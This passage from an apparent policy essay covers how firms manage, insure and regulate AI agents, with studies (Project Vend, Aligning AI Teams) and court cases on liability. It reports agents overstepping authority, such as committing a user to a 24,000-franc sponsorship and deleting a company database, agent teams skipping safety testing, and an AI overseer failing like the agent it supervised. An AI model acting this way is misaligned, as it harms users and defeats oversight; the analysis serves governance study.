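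Across the whole sample, the label had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. Managers in the AI tool group scored 48 on average, and the other two groups were within one point of that. The estimate is precise enough that an average fall of more than about four points is unlikely.

The effects appeared among managers whose firms already list AI agents on their charts.

| Outcome in this subgroup | With the "AI tool" label | Change with the "AI employee" label | Relative change |
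|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score, out of 100 | 44 | down 7 points | down 16% |
| Managers requesting a second review when it could cost them | 50% | up 22 percentage points | up 44% |
| Responsibility managers assigned to themselves | 51% | down 9 percentage points | down 18% |
| Responsibility managers assigned to the AI system | 19% | up 8 percentage points | up 44% |

The human employee label did not produce a similar decline in review quality, so the word "employee" alone does not explain the result.

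### Why managers might check less

Wiles explains the result with a comparison in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. People who find an error in their spreadsheet think they made a mistake, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might think Steve had made it. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, describes a real firm where people ask why an agent named Kevin made a mistake. In The Star's *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), Wiles also speculates that managers blame the technical team or the executives who wanted AI employees.

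The shift in responsibility fits these explanations, although the experiment does not show that the shift caused the weaker reviews. People may also check an AI system's work less even when they accept in principle that humans must answer for it. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), respondents explained why they wanted certain qualities less from AI than from human colleagues, and in 59% of those answers they said that accountability had to remain human.

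The rise in requests for a second review is harder to interpret. Study co-author Matthew Kropp describes it as passing the buck in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026). But almost every manager asked for a second review when it was free, so the researchers also attached a reward to the question. Managers who requested a review gained three reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors, and lost three if they had caught more. Most had probably caught fewer than half, so asking was the right choice. In the subgroup, the AI employee label even made managers' requests match their performance more closely. They seem to have checked less carefully and then, often correctly, asked somebody else to check, which still takes up a colleague's time.

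Fuller expects staff to be more willing to adopt agents that are treated more like employees. The experiment found no such benefit from the label, but about 90% of the managers already wanted to adopt AI tools, which left little room for an increase.

### How much the subgroup result can bear

Several accounts give a larger effect and leave out the subgroup. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, says managers identified 18% fewer errors when the AI was an employee. *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (O'Donnell, 2026) repeats the figure as if it applied to managers generally. The March 2026 draft by Wiles and colleagues, marked as preliminary, gives 16% for the subgroup only, and HCAMag reports that the latest version, from July 2026, does the same. The 18% may come from a different measure or analysis. In the March draft, the share of errors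 caught, taken alone, fell from 37% to about 30% in the subgroup, a relative drop of about 19%.

The small size of the subgroup matters more than the difference between 16% and 18%. If 23% of the 813 managers belonged to it, it had about 190 people, or just over 60 for each label. The review scores come from even fewer people, because 100 of the 813 did not submit their documents. Wiles and colleagues estimate that the AI employee label lowered scores by about 8 points more in firms that list agents than in other firms, but the margin of error runs from about 1 point to 16. The statistical evidence is stronger for second reviews and weaker for responsibility, where the results would miss the usual 5% threshold for significance.

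Researchers who compare enough subgroups will eventually find an effect by chance. Wiles and colleagues registered their outcomes in advance, but their draft does not state whether they also registered this split. They justify it by arguing that managers will take the label seriously only where their own firm does. They also split the sample by firm size, industry and daily use of AI, and none of these splits produced the same pattern. That makes chance a less likely explanation. However, although the researchers assigned the labels at random, firms chose whether to list agents, so those that do may differ from others in ways the survey did not measure.

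The descriptions of the author also differed in more than the label. Finance managers in the AI tool group read that they had "recently started using" the tool, while those in the AI employee group read that ALEX-3 had joined their team six months earlier. A manager might reasonably check a new tool more carefully than one used for six months. The human Alex had also been there for six months without a similar drop in checking, but people may judge a machine's record differently.

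The study gives firms reason to be cautious about putting agents on their organisation charts, especially as the label brought no measured benefit. It does not show that the label would make managers at every firm miss 16% or 18% more errors. It also does not test the full management scheme that supporters of the employee view propose, because the managers had no written review standard or record of the agent's past errors. But the managers knew that ALEX-3 reported to them, which suggests that appointing a supervisor is not enough to ensure careful supervision.

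### An AI shopkeeper with an AI manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) provides some evidence on whether management changes how agents behave. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, had an agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop began as a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees, through the office messaging system.

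In the first phase, in early 2025, Claudius ran on the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money. One customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, but Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid and gave discounts to customers who pressed for them. For a time it also told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

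Correcting the agent had little lasting effect. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made no sense when almost all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed, announced that it would end discount codes, and was offering them again within days. Anthropic identifies learning and memory as major problems in this phase. A manager can usually expect a clerk to remember an instruction to stop giving discounts, but with an agent, somebody may have to change the prompt, the tools or the stored notes before the correction lasts.

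Claudius also behaved in ways that a manager of people would be unlikely to test for. Over two days, it described a conversation with an employee who did not exist and said it would deliver goods in person wearing a blue blazer. When people questioned this, it tried to email Anthropic's security staff. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius tools to see what each item had cost, keep records of customers and orders, and collect payment before ordering. Claudius still had to ask a person before buying anything. Anthropic also changed the prompt so that Claudius had to research prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. Its quotes became higher and its delivery estimates longer, but both were more realistic. Anthropic considers this one of the most effective changes. In the second phase,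 the business mostly stopped having weeks with a loss.

The company also gave Claudius a manager, an AI "CEO" named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and whose approval was required for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But Seymour approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop an item's full price, while a discount costs only part of it. The two agents sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic concludes that the shop may have made money in spite of the CEO.

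Anthropic says this happened because both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its weaknesses. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Anthropic had more success with a third agent, which designed and ordered custom clothing and other branded goods. It attributes this partly to keeping that agent's job clearly separate from Claudius's.

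The improvement did not hold when the customers changed. Anthropic let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the system in their newsroom. Gardhouse and colleagues report that it lost over $1,000 there, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish, though the newspaper's headline put the loss at hundreds of dollars. Anthropic acknowledges that its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, so some of the better results at its office may have come from customers pushing less.

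The models, tools, prompts and customers in Project Vend all changed over the same period, so its results cannot show how much the new procedure contributed. They do include a clear example of an AI monitor failing in the same ways as the agent it oversees, which Kolt warned about.

### Responsibility in a team of agents

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, ran a more controlled test of how organisation affects agents. They gave the same job to one agent and to a team of nine agents running on the same model. In the team, a project manager agent divided the job into eight parts and gave each part to a coding agent. The researchers repeated this about 30 times for each arrangement, with each of five Claude models.

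One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had two goals, to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 to meet the first goal. Even if it treated nobody unnecessarily, the average cost would be $1,445, so the agents could not meet both goals and had to choose which to put first.

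Teams of agents made worse choices on safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points with two other recent models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, and 5 points or less with the remaining two. The second job was to write a program that recommends news articles without spreading misinformation. On that job, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A firm therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's results on another job.

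Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Psychologists have long studied it among bystanders at emergencies. The researchers had another AI model read the records of each run. On the sepsis job, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. Once the researchers accounted statistically for these three behaviours, the average gap shrank from 24 points to 4.

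This is strong evidence that the behaviours accompany the gap, but it does not prove that they cause it, because the researchers did not assign the behaviours at random. The model that read the records also had access to each program's final results, which could have influenced its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation. On the news job, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

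The study's most useful findings are about remedies. Many ordinary management practices did not reliably help. These included telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system, having agents report concerns to the project manager, and having them review each other's work, even when the reviewers' instructions stressed safety. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models on the sepsis job.

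Naming a safety lead, one coding agent responsible for the finished program's safety and allowed to change any file, worked better. On the sepsis job, this raised the share of cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points compared with an ordinary team. A document setting out the safety requirements raised it by 15 points, and the two together raised it by 32. The document probably worked by making agents' individual decisions more cautious, since it did not lead them to test more or find more problems. The combination was also the most reliable remedy on the news job, though with one model it closed only part of the gap.

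Srinivasan and colleagues found a similar pattern when teams of agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ordinary clients and some for clients who wanted help with things like evading sanctions. An AI model scored how ethical the proposals were. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored lower than a single agent, but adding an independent ethics lead raised their scores above the single agent's. For most of the other models, the gap was smaller even before the lead was added.

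These results support part of the employee view, because giving one agent a defined responsibility and the authority to act on it changed what the team produced. The evidence is limited because all the models came from Anthropic, and the researchers designed the two programming jobs so that more safety meant giving up more money or readers. Adding the safety lead also mostly restored what a single agent would have done, so a firm that does not need a team can avoid the problem by using one agent.

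Srinivasan and colleagues show that when agents have narrow roles, none of them may be responsible for the safety of the whole system. Their remedy, a lead agent that can change everything, also conflicts with the six cyber security agencies' advice to divide work among agents with separate roles. An attacker would gain much more by taking over the lead than by taking over an agent with a narrow role. A firm might instead let the lead test the whole system and block its release but not edit it, though the study did not test this arrangement.

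### Giving agents roles without calling them employees

A firm can define an agent's role in its prompt and permissions without presenting the agent to staff as an employee. The organization chart could show only the human manager who answers for the agents.

Wiles and colleagues recommend that firms with agents on the org chart pair each one with an accountable person, set minimum standards for reviewing important work, and adopt rules that stop a second review from replacing the first. Kropp told Fortune that firms may still name their agents and list them on the chart, provided they manage the effect on staff.

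None of these studies tested whether such measures restore careful checking. Wiles and colleagues could test this by repeating their experiment in firms that list agents and describing both the tool and the AI employee as six months old. Before the task began, the researchers would tell half the managers that they would be personally accountable for every error they missed.

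## Who pays when an agent causes harm

Even a well-supervised agent will sometimes harm somebody outside the firm that runs it, and a court then has to decide who bears the loss. It can do this without settling what an AI agent is. As the law firm Jones Walker explains, Gervais and Nay separate a system's status (whether it is a legal person) from attribution (which people or firms are responsible for what it does). Courts have begun to rule on attribution but have said little about status.

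### What courts have decided

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of buying the ticket, but it linked to a page that said they could not apply after travelling. Moffatt paid about 1,630 Canadian dollars for two flights and applied for the reduced fare, but Air Canada refused. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02, including interest and fees.

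The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, which makes a seller pay for carelessly giving a customer false information that the customer reasonably relies on. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called the argument "remarkable". It held that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website", and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another.

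The tribunal found that Air Canada itself had been careless, so it did not need vicarious liability, and it did not call the chatbot the airline's agent. But it had no evidence of how the chatbot worked, and it did not discuss testing in its reasons. It inferred carelessness mainly from the chatbot's wrong answer, which in practice comes close to liability without fault. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts.

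A German court ruled similarly in June 2026 on the AI summaries in Google's search results. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own expression and rejected the defence that users can check for themselves.

In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a job applicant sued the company that supplied the hiring software, not the employers that used it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment platform and was rejected for all of them, once at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after applying. He alleges that Workday's AI screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday answered that it only sells software and that the federal discrimination statutes do not cover it.

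Those statutes define an "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court for the Northern District of California ruled that Workday could be such an agent if its customers had given it the job of rejecting applicants. By contrast, if an employer used a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker would not be an agent, because the spreadsheet plays no part in hiring decisions. Lin saw no reason to treat Workday differently for using software instead of people to screen applicants.

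At the hearing, Lin had asked about a vendor that secretly designs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers using the tool would not know, so nobody could show that they intended to discriminate. If the law did not cover the vendor either, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

The order concludes that the complaint adequately alleges that Workday itself, not its software, is the employer's agent. The law firm FKKS instead describes the court as reasoning that the AI tools could function as the agent. The difference matters to applicants because a screening tool cannot pay damages. Mobley has not yet proved his allegations, which Lin had to assume were true at that stage.

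In May 2025, the court provisionally let other applicants join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, Lin allowed claims under California law to proceed. She also refused to dismiss a claim that the software treats employment gaps as a sign of disability.

Workday asked the court on November 10 to break up the age group and refuse wider class actions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000. It also argues that each employer's recruiters decided whom to reject, so a court could only decide job by job whether Workday had acted as an agent. Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

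Neither the chatbot nor the screening tools carried out long tasks on their own. The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity involves an agent that does, because Comet logs in to customers' Amazon accounts and completes purchases. In March 2026, a federal court temporarily barred Comet from doing so. According to FKKS, the court thought Comet entered Amazon's systems with the customer's permission but without Amazon's.

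The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban in August. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the judges thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that Comet had "accessed" its servers in breach of computer-hacking laws. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the court considered the user, rather than Perplexity, to be accessing the site through the agent. The court left its ruling in place in September (*Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, MediaPost, 2026).

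This reasoning seems to fit the software view better than it fits Perplexity's comparison with a human assistant. An assistant who logged in with a customer's password would also be using the site, but the court considered only the customer. The ruling, however, is a prediction about one claim under hacking laws. It does not settle who pays if Comet buys the wrong thing, and a court could still hold Perplexity liable for a badly designed product.

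### Harm that nobody intended

In 2024, Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley argued that Workday knew about its tools' effects, but knowing about a discriminatory effect is not the same as intending it. His federal claims of "disparate impact" survived because they require only that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group.

Agents are likely to cause more harm that looks deliberate but that nobody planned. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The copyright owners cannot sue the agents, the user did not know about the copying, and the developer can point out that the agent has many lawful uses.

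Ayres and Balkin would judge AI in such cases by objective standards, which do not depend on what anyone was thinking. The law already applies such standards to people in two ways. It sometimes ascribes an intention, for instance by treating people who know that an injury is practically certain as having intended it. It also holds people to a standard of behaviour, so a driver who causes a crash cannot escape liability by proving he did his best.

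Ayres and Balkin propose that where a rule depends on intention, courts should presume that an AI program intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where the law requires a human to have acted knowingly or recklessly, courts would instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care. The duty would fall on these people because Ayres and Balkin see programs as technologies that people use, not as responsible actors.

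Ayres and Balkin base their argument on why the law considers people's states of mind. In the United States, a politician who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. This rule lets some falsehoods go unpunished so that people are not afraid to speak. A program has no political liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence. If a language model invents a criminal record for a politician, Ayres and Balkin would therefore compare the model to a badly designed product, not a reckless journalist. A court would ask whether the developers chose the training data carefully, tested the model, filtered its output and warned users.

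Critics can object that people also use these programs to find information, and that developers who fear lawsuits may block true statements along with false ones. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law does not excuse a malicious human speaker just because an audience wants to listen. This is only a partial answer, because the human speaker would still be held to a more forgiving standard than the developer. Their case is stronger when the harm does not come from speech, since requiring a landlord to take reasonable care with an agent that controls the plumbing does not threaten anyone's freedom of expression.

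They add that replacing a person with an AI agent should not lower anyone's duty of care. For example, a firm that uses an agent to manage clients' investments should owe those clients the same high duty as a firm with human advisers would.

Gervais and Nay keep the question of intention and offer factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. They rely on experiments in which agents persisted with goals and developed their own strategies. Their approach could help where a law punishes only deliberate conduct, but a victim would need evidence of how the agent behaved. Objective standards require less of that evidence, though a victim must still show that someone failed to meet them.

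An agent can cause harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability when such care cannot eliminate the risk.

### A flooded shop

Suppose a landlord uses an AI agent to run a building's heating and water. The agent opens a valve and floods a neighbour's shop, causing $400,000 of damage. The landlord had not installed a separate shut-off system, which would have cost $15,000 a year and prevented the flood.

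American courts often judge carelessness by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent, a test classically stated in Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing*. Suppose a shut-off system costs $15,000 a year and would prevent a flood that causes $400,000 in damage. Leaving it out looks negligent if the chance of a flood is above 3.75% a year, because the expected loss is then more than the system costs. At 5%, the expected loss is $20,000, while at 3% it is $12,000.

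The table shows who would bear the loss from the flood under each of four rules, assuming that the landlord and the developer can afford to pay and that the A-corp is liable without fault.

| Rule | Flood risk of 5% a year | Flood risk of 3% a year | What the rule encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Landlord pays $400,000 | Shop bears $400,000 | The landlord installs the system at 5% but not at 3% |
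| Product liability, if the developer's only safer design costs $15,000 a year | Developer pays $400,000 | Shop bears $400,000 | The developer builds in safeguards that are worth their cost |
| Employer-style liability without fault | Landlord pays $400,000 | Landlord pays $400,000 | The landlord installs the system at 5%, and at either risk uses the agent only if its benefits exceed its full cost |
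| A-corp with $100,000 and no insurance | A-corp pays $100,000; shop bears $300,000 | A-corp pays $100,000; shop bears $300,000 | The A-corp leaves out the system at either risk |

In a negligence claim, the shop's main difficulty would be proving the risk. A developer whose agents run 100 similar buildings would expect five floods a year at the higher rate and three at the lower one, but could easily see four at either rate. The shop might do better by showing that the landlord had supervised the agent carelessly. If the building agent had opened the wrong valve a month earlier and the landlord had done nothing, the shop would not need to prove the exact risk.

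Negligence also lets a careful landlord ignore the risk that remains. Suppose the agent costs $8,000 a year less than a human caretaker who would never cause a flood. At a 3% risk, using the agent leaves the shop with an expected loss of $12,000 a year. Together the landlord and the shop are $4,000 a year worse off, but the landlord has no financial reason to keep the caretaker.

**Product liability.** The shop could also sue the agent's developer. It would have to prove a defect, even though lawyers often describe product liability as strict. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its own design, perhaps because of a corrupted update. It can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a danger. If the alleged defect is in the design itself, courts may ask whether a safer alternative was available. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues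 in LLM-based agentic systems*, note that this test can resemble a negligence inquiry.

If the developer's only alternative were the $15,000 shut-off system, cost and risk would compare as they did for the landlord. But a developer might prevent the flood more cheaply, for example with software that requires a person's approval before the valve opens. If this approval step cost $2,000 a year per building, leaving it out would look unreasonable at any risk above 0.5%, and the developer would probably have to pay in both versions of the case. FKKS expects plaintiffs to argue that agents are defective if they can take high-stakes actions without human approval.

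The shop would also have to persuade the court that the agent is a product. According to Gabison and Xian, software has features of both products and services, and agents become more like services as they become more autonomous. For services, courts usually ask whether the provider took reasonable care, so the shop could lose the advantage of strict liability if the agent is highly autonomous.

Under employer-style liability, the landlord is liable without fault, so the shop recovers its loss at either level of risk. Lior proposes this rule. Diamantis would first ask whether the employer would have been liable if a human caretaker had opened the valve. American courts do not currently treat software as an employee for this purpose. English law created strict liability for some escapes of water in *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), after a reservoir flooded a mine, but American courts generally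 do not apply that rule to ordinary plumbing.

Under liability without fault, the landlord would still not install the shut-off system at a 3% risk, because the expected damages of $12,000 a year are less than the system's $15,000 cost. But the landlord would keep the caretaker rather than use the agent, because the landlord would now bear the $12,000, which outweighs the $8,000 saving. The task of estimating the risk would also move from the shop to the landlord, who is in a better position to do it.

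One drawback of the rule is that a shop expecting full compensation has less reason to keep its stock off the floor, although a court can reduce the damages if the shop was careless.

The landlord might instead turn the building over to an A-corp with $100,000. Because the A-corp can lose no more than that, its expected loss is $5,000 a year at a 5% risk and $3,000 at 3%. It would save money by installing the $15,000 system only if the risk were above 15%. At 5%, the system would lose the company money, even though its total benefit to everyone exceeds its cost.

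The shop could still sue the landlord for carelessly letting the A-corp run the building without the system. That claim would have a good chance at 5% but would probably fail at 3%.

Mukherjee and Chang describe how, under Roman law, a master could give a slave a fund to trade with. The master was fully liable for deals he had ordered, but liable only up to the fund's value for other deals connected with it. Anyone who doubted that the fund was large enough could refuse to trade or demand a better price. The shop had no such choice, because it never agreed to deal with the A-corp. A limit on liability is therefore easier to defend for contracts than for accidents.

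Compulsory insurance of $400,000 would compensate the shop and could also correct the A-corp's incentives. At a 5% risk, an insurer would have to charge at least $20,000 a year to cover expected claims. If the insurer charged much less after the shut-off system was installed, the A-corp would save money by installing it.

### Dividing the loss between developer and deployer

The landlord and the developer may both have been careless. Ayres and Balkin would give each company in the supply chain duties that match its role in training a model, adapting it or offering it to users. A jury might find the developer 60% at fault for omitting the approval step and the landlord 40% at fault for ignoring an earlier leak. The developer's share would be $240,000 and the landlord's $160,000.

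If the developer went bankrupt, the shop could still collect the full $400,000 from the landlord in states that apply joint and several liability. In states where each defendant pays only its own share, the shop would lose the developer's $240,000 share.

Economists generally want liability to fall on whoever can prevent an accident most cheaply. Gabison and Xian explain that this may be the developer, because users often cannot detect or repair a defect in an agent. But a developer cannot foresee every place where someone might use its agent. Gabison and Xian suggest that developers and users divide the risk by contract, but only after legislators and courts have made clear who is liable without a contract.

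FKKS expects firms that deploy agents to ask vendors to cover their losses, and expects vendors to try to limit their liability and require human oversight. A large developer could probably impose its terms on a small landlord. The contract would not bind the shop, which could still sue either the developer or the landlord.

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes using an agent's activity log to decide how to divide responsibility. In one of Yao's cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

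Heyneman had authorised the agent to seek access to the event but not to buy a major sponsorship. The log could show whether the agent ever asked him to approve the sponsorship. Yao compares an agent that drifts from its task to an employee on a "frolic", a personal detour for which an employer is not vicariously liable. Yao would address such drift partly through strict product liability, which falls on the developer.

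The landlord of the flooded building might have told the agent to keep the water pressure below a certain level. If the log showed that the agent opened the valve to stay below that level, the landlord would have a weak argument that the agent had departed from its task. If the agent had instead tested valves unrelated to its instructions, the developer would bear more of the blame.

The log is better evidence for courts than guesses about what a model "wanted". However, if courts use the comparison with a frolic, a landlord could benefit from choosing an erratic agent, since its strangest actions would be the easiest to blame on the developer. A court could avoid this by also asking whether the landlord had been careless in selecting or supervising the agent. The shop would also need access to the log, which the landlord or the developer would normally hold.

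### New rules in California and the European Union

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Air Canada's argument would therefore fail in California whether a developer or a deployer made it.

AB 316 does not make anyone liable without fault. The landlord could still argue that the flood was unforeseeable, that reasonable care did not require the shut-off system, or that the developer was to blame. At a 3% risk, the shop would probably still lose a negligence case. Yao also points out that the law sets no rule for dividing responsibility between user and developer.

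In autumn 2026, several US senators from both parties called for makers and users of advanced AI models to face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses the models. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that the senators argued liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Member states must put the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. The previous directive, from 1985, still governs older products.

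An injured person still has to prove a defect, but the new directive makes this easier. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when they judge whether it is defective. Manufacturers can be liable for defects that appear later through software updates, or through a lack of necessary security updates, if the updates are within their control. These rules suit agents better than judging a product only as it was on the day of sale.

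The directive would probably not help the flooded shop if the case arose in Europe. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, and it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, such as the shop's stock and fittings. A tenant whose furniture was ruined by the same water could claim against the agent's developer if the agent was defective. The shop would have to rely on national law, where it might again need to prove that the landlord or the developer had been careless.

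## What regulators have chosen so far

Regulators can tell firms what to do before an agent causes harm, whereas courts decide who pays afterwards. Outside the European Union, most regulators have done this through voluntary guidance. They have set binding conditions mainly for jobs that already required a licence when people did them, such as driving a car or renewing a prescription.

### Singapore's voluntary framework

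Singapore published its framework for agentic AI on January 22, 2026. The ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), calls it the first in the world to include a comprehensive guide for businesses. IMDA revised it in May after comments from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out.

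IMDA asks firms to limit an agent's risks before deployment, make people accountable for it, add technical controls and train its users. The limits and controls come mostly from software security. For example, IMDA would rather have firms block an agent's access to a tool than tell the agent in a prompt not to use it. Each agent should have its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. As a rule of thumb, users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

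The parts on accountability come closer to staff supervision, but they apply it to the people who review the agent's actions. IMDA suggests that firms track how often reviewers reject or change those actions and how long they take to decide. Reviewers who approve requests very quickly are probably not reading them. A low rejection rate is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the agent rarely makes mistakes.

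One of IMDA's case studies resembles a licensing system inside a single company. Dayos, which automates business software, scored each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. For about 60% of requests, such as password resets, the agent acts without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

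The scoring is sensible, but Dayos may be wrong to treat password resets as fully reversible. An attacker who persuades the agent to reset someone else's password can copy files before anyone notices, and changing the password again will not undo the copying. The audit might find the mistake two weeks later.

Another case study shows how much freedom a voluntary framework leaves companies. Stability Solutions, which builds data infrastructure, runs 26 agents around the clock and gives its internal system access to as much information as possible so that it can coordinate teams. This is hard to reconcile with IMDA's own advice on least privilege. The company is much stricter with an agent that talks to outsiders, giving it a selected set of data and having employees check each message before it reaches the agent.

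### Security advice from six agencies

The joint guidance from cyber security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom is more cautious. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies involved, announced its release on May 1. The guidance is non-binding general advice. The agencies suggest that organisations limit agents to low-risk tasks and first consider whether they could simplify a repetitive process or stop doing it.

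Most of the recommendations from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are software controls, but a few resemble the way a firm manages staff. The agencies would widen an agent's autonomy in stages and give it a trust score that falls after unusual behaviour. Moderate-stakes actions would need several agents to agree, and high-stakes actions would also need a person's approval. Agreement among agents is a weak safeguard if they all run on the same model. In Project Vend, the shopkeeping agent and its AI manager were both ready to sign the same illegal onion contract.

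The agencies also want agents to prove cryptographically that they are running the expected, unmodified code. This would detect an agent that an attacker had altered, but it would not have helped PocketOS, where an agent that showed no sign of tampering deleted the company's database.

The agencies tell each organisation to define in its own policies who is legally accountable for its agents. Such a policy can settle whether the finance director or the head of IT answers to the board, but it can't take away an injured customer's right to sue the firm.

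In August 2026, the Australian agency that led the work gave individuals similar advice after an incident in which it saw signs of an agent pursuing its goal in an unintended way (ASD, 2026). It told them to give agents only low-risk tasks and to review what the agents do. Most people who let an agent shop with a stored card or sort their email probably don't consider those tasks risky, so such general advice may not change much.

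### American standards for agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards but does not regulate companies. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes a programme of voluntary guidelines, industry-led standards, support for open protocols that let agents work with other systems, and research on security and identity. The purpose is partly commercial. NIST warns in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* that without reliable agents that can work together, companies may face a fragmented market and slow adoption. It also wants to keep the United States ahead in the technology.

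NIST's project to extend existing login standards to agents is the part most relevant to governance. The project would examine records that let an investigator trace an action to a particular agent, and then to the person who gave the agent its permissions, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. These records would serve some of the same purposes as the registers that some academics propose, but only people with access to the firm's records could use them.

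The work is still at an early stage. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) opened a NIST series on agent identity in August, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed with design principles in late October. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that, according to intelligence official Doug Cossa, federal agencies also have no unified way to establish the identity of their own agents.

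A voluntary standard can still become hard to avoid. If banks accepted payments only from agents that met a NIST standard, companies would have to follow it to do business. Legislators could also write the standard into law, much as the EU AI Act relies on technical standards to fill in its broad requirements.

### Australia's financial regulator

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises banks, insurers and pension funds. In late 2025 it examined how some of the largest were using AI, and in April 2026 it wrote to the whole industry about its findings. APRA said in a press release that it was "not proposing to introduce additional requirements at this stage". But the letter has more force than the Singaporean or American documents, because these firms already have binding duties to manage their risks. APRA (2026) applies those duties to AI and threatens enforcement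 against firms that fail to control it.

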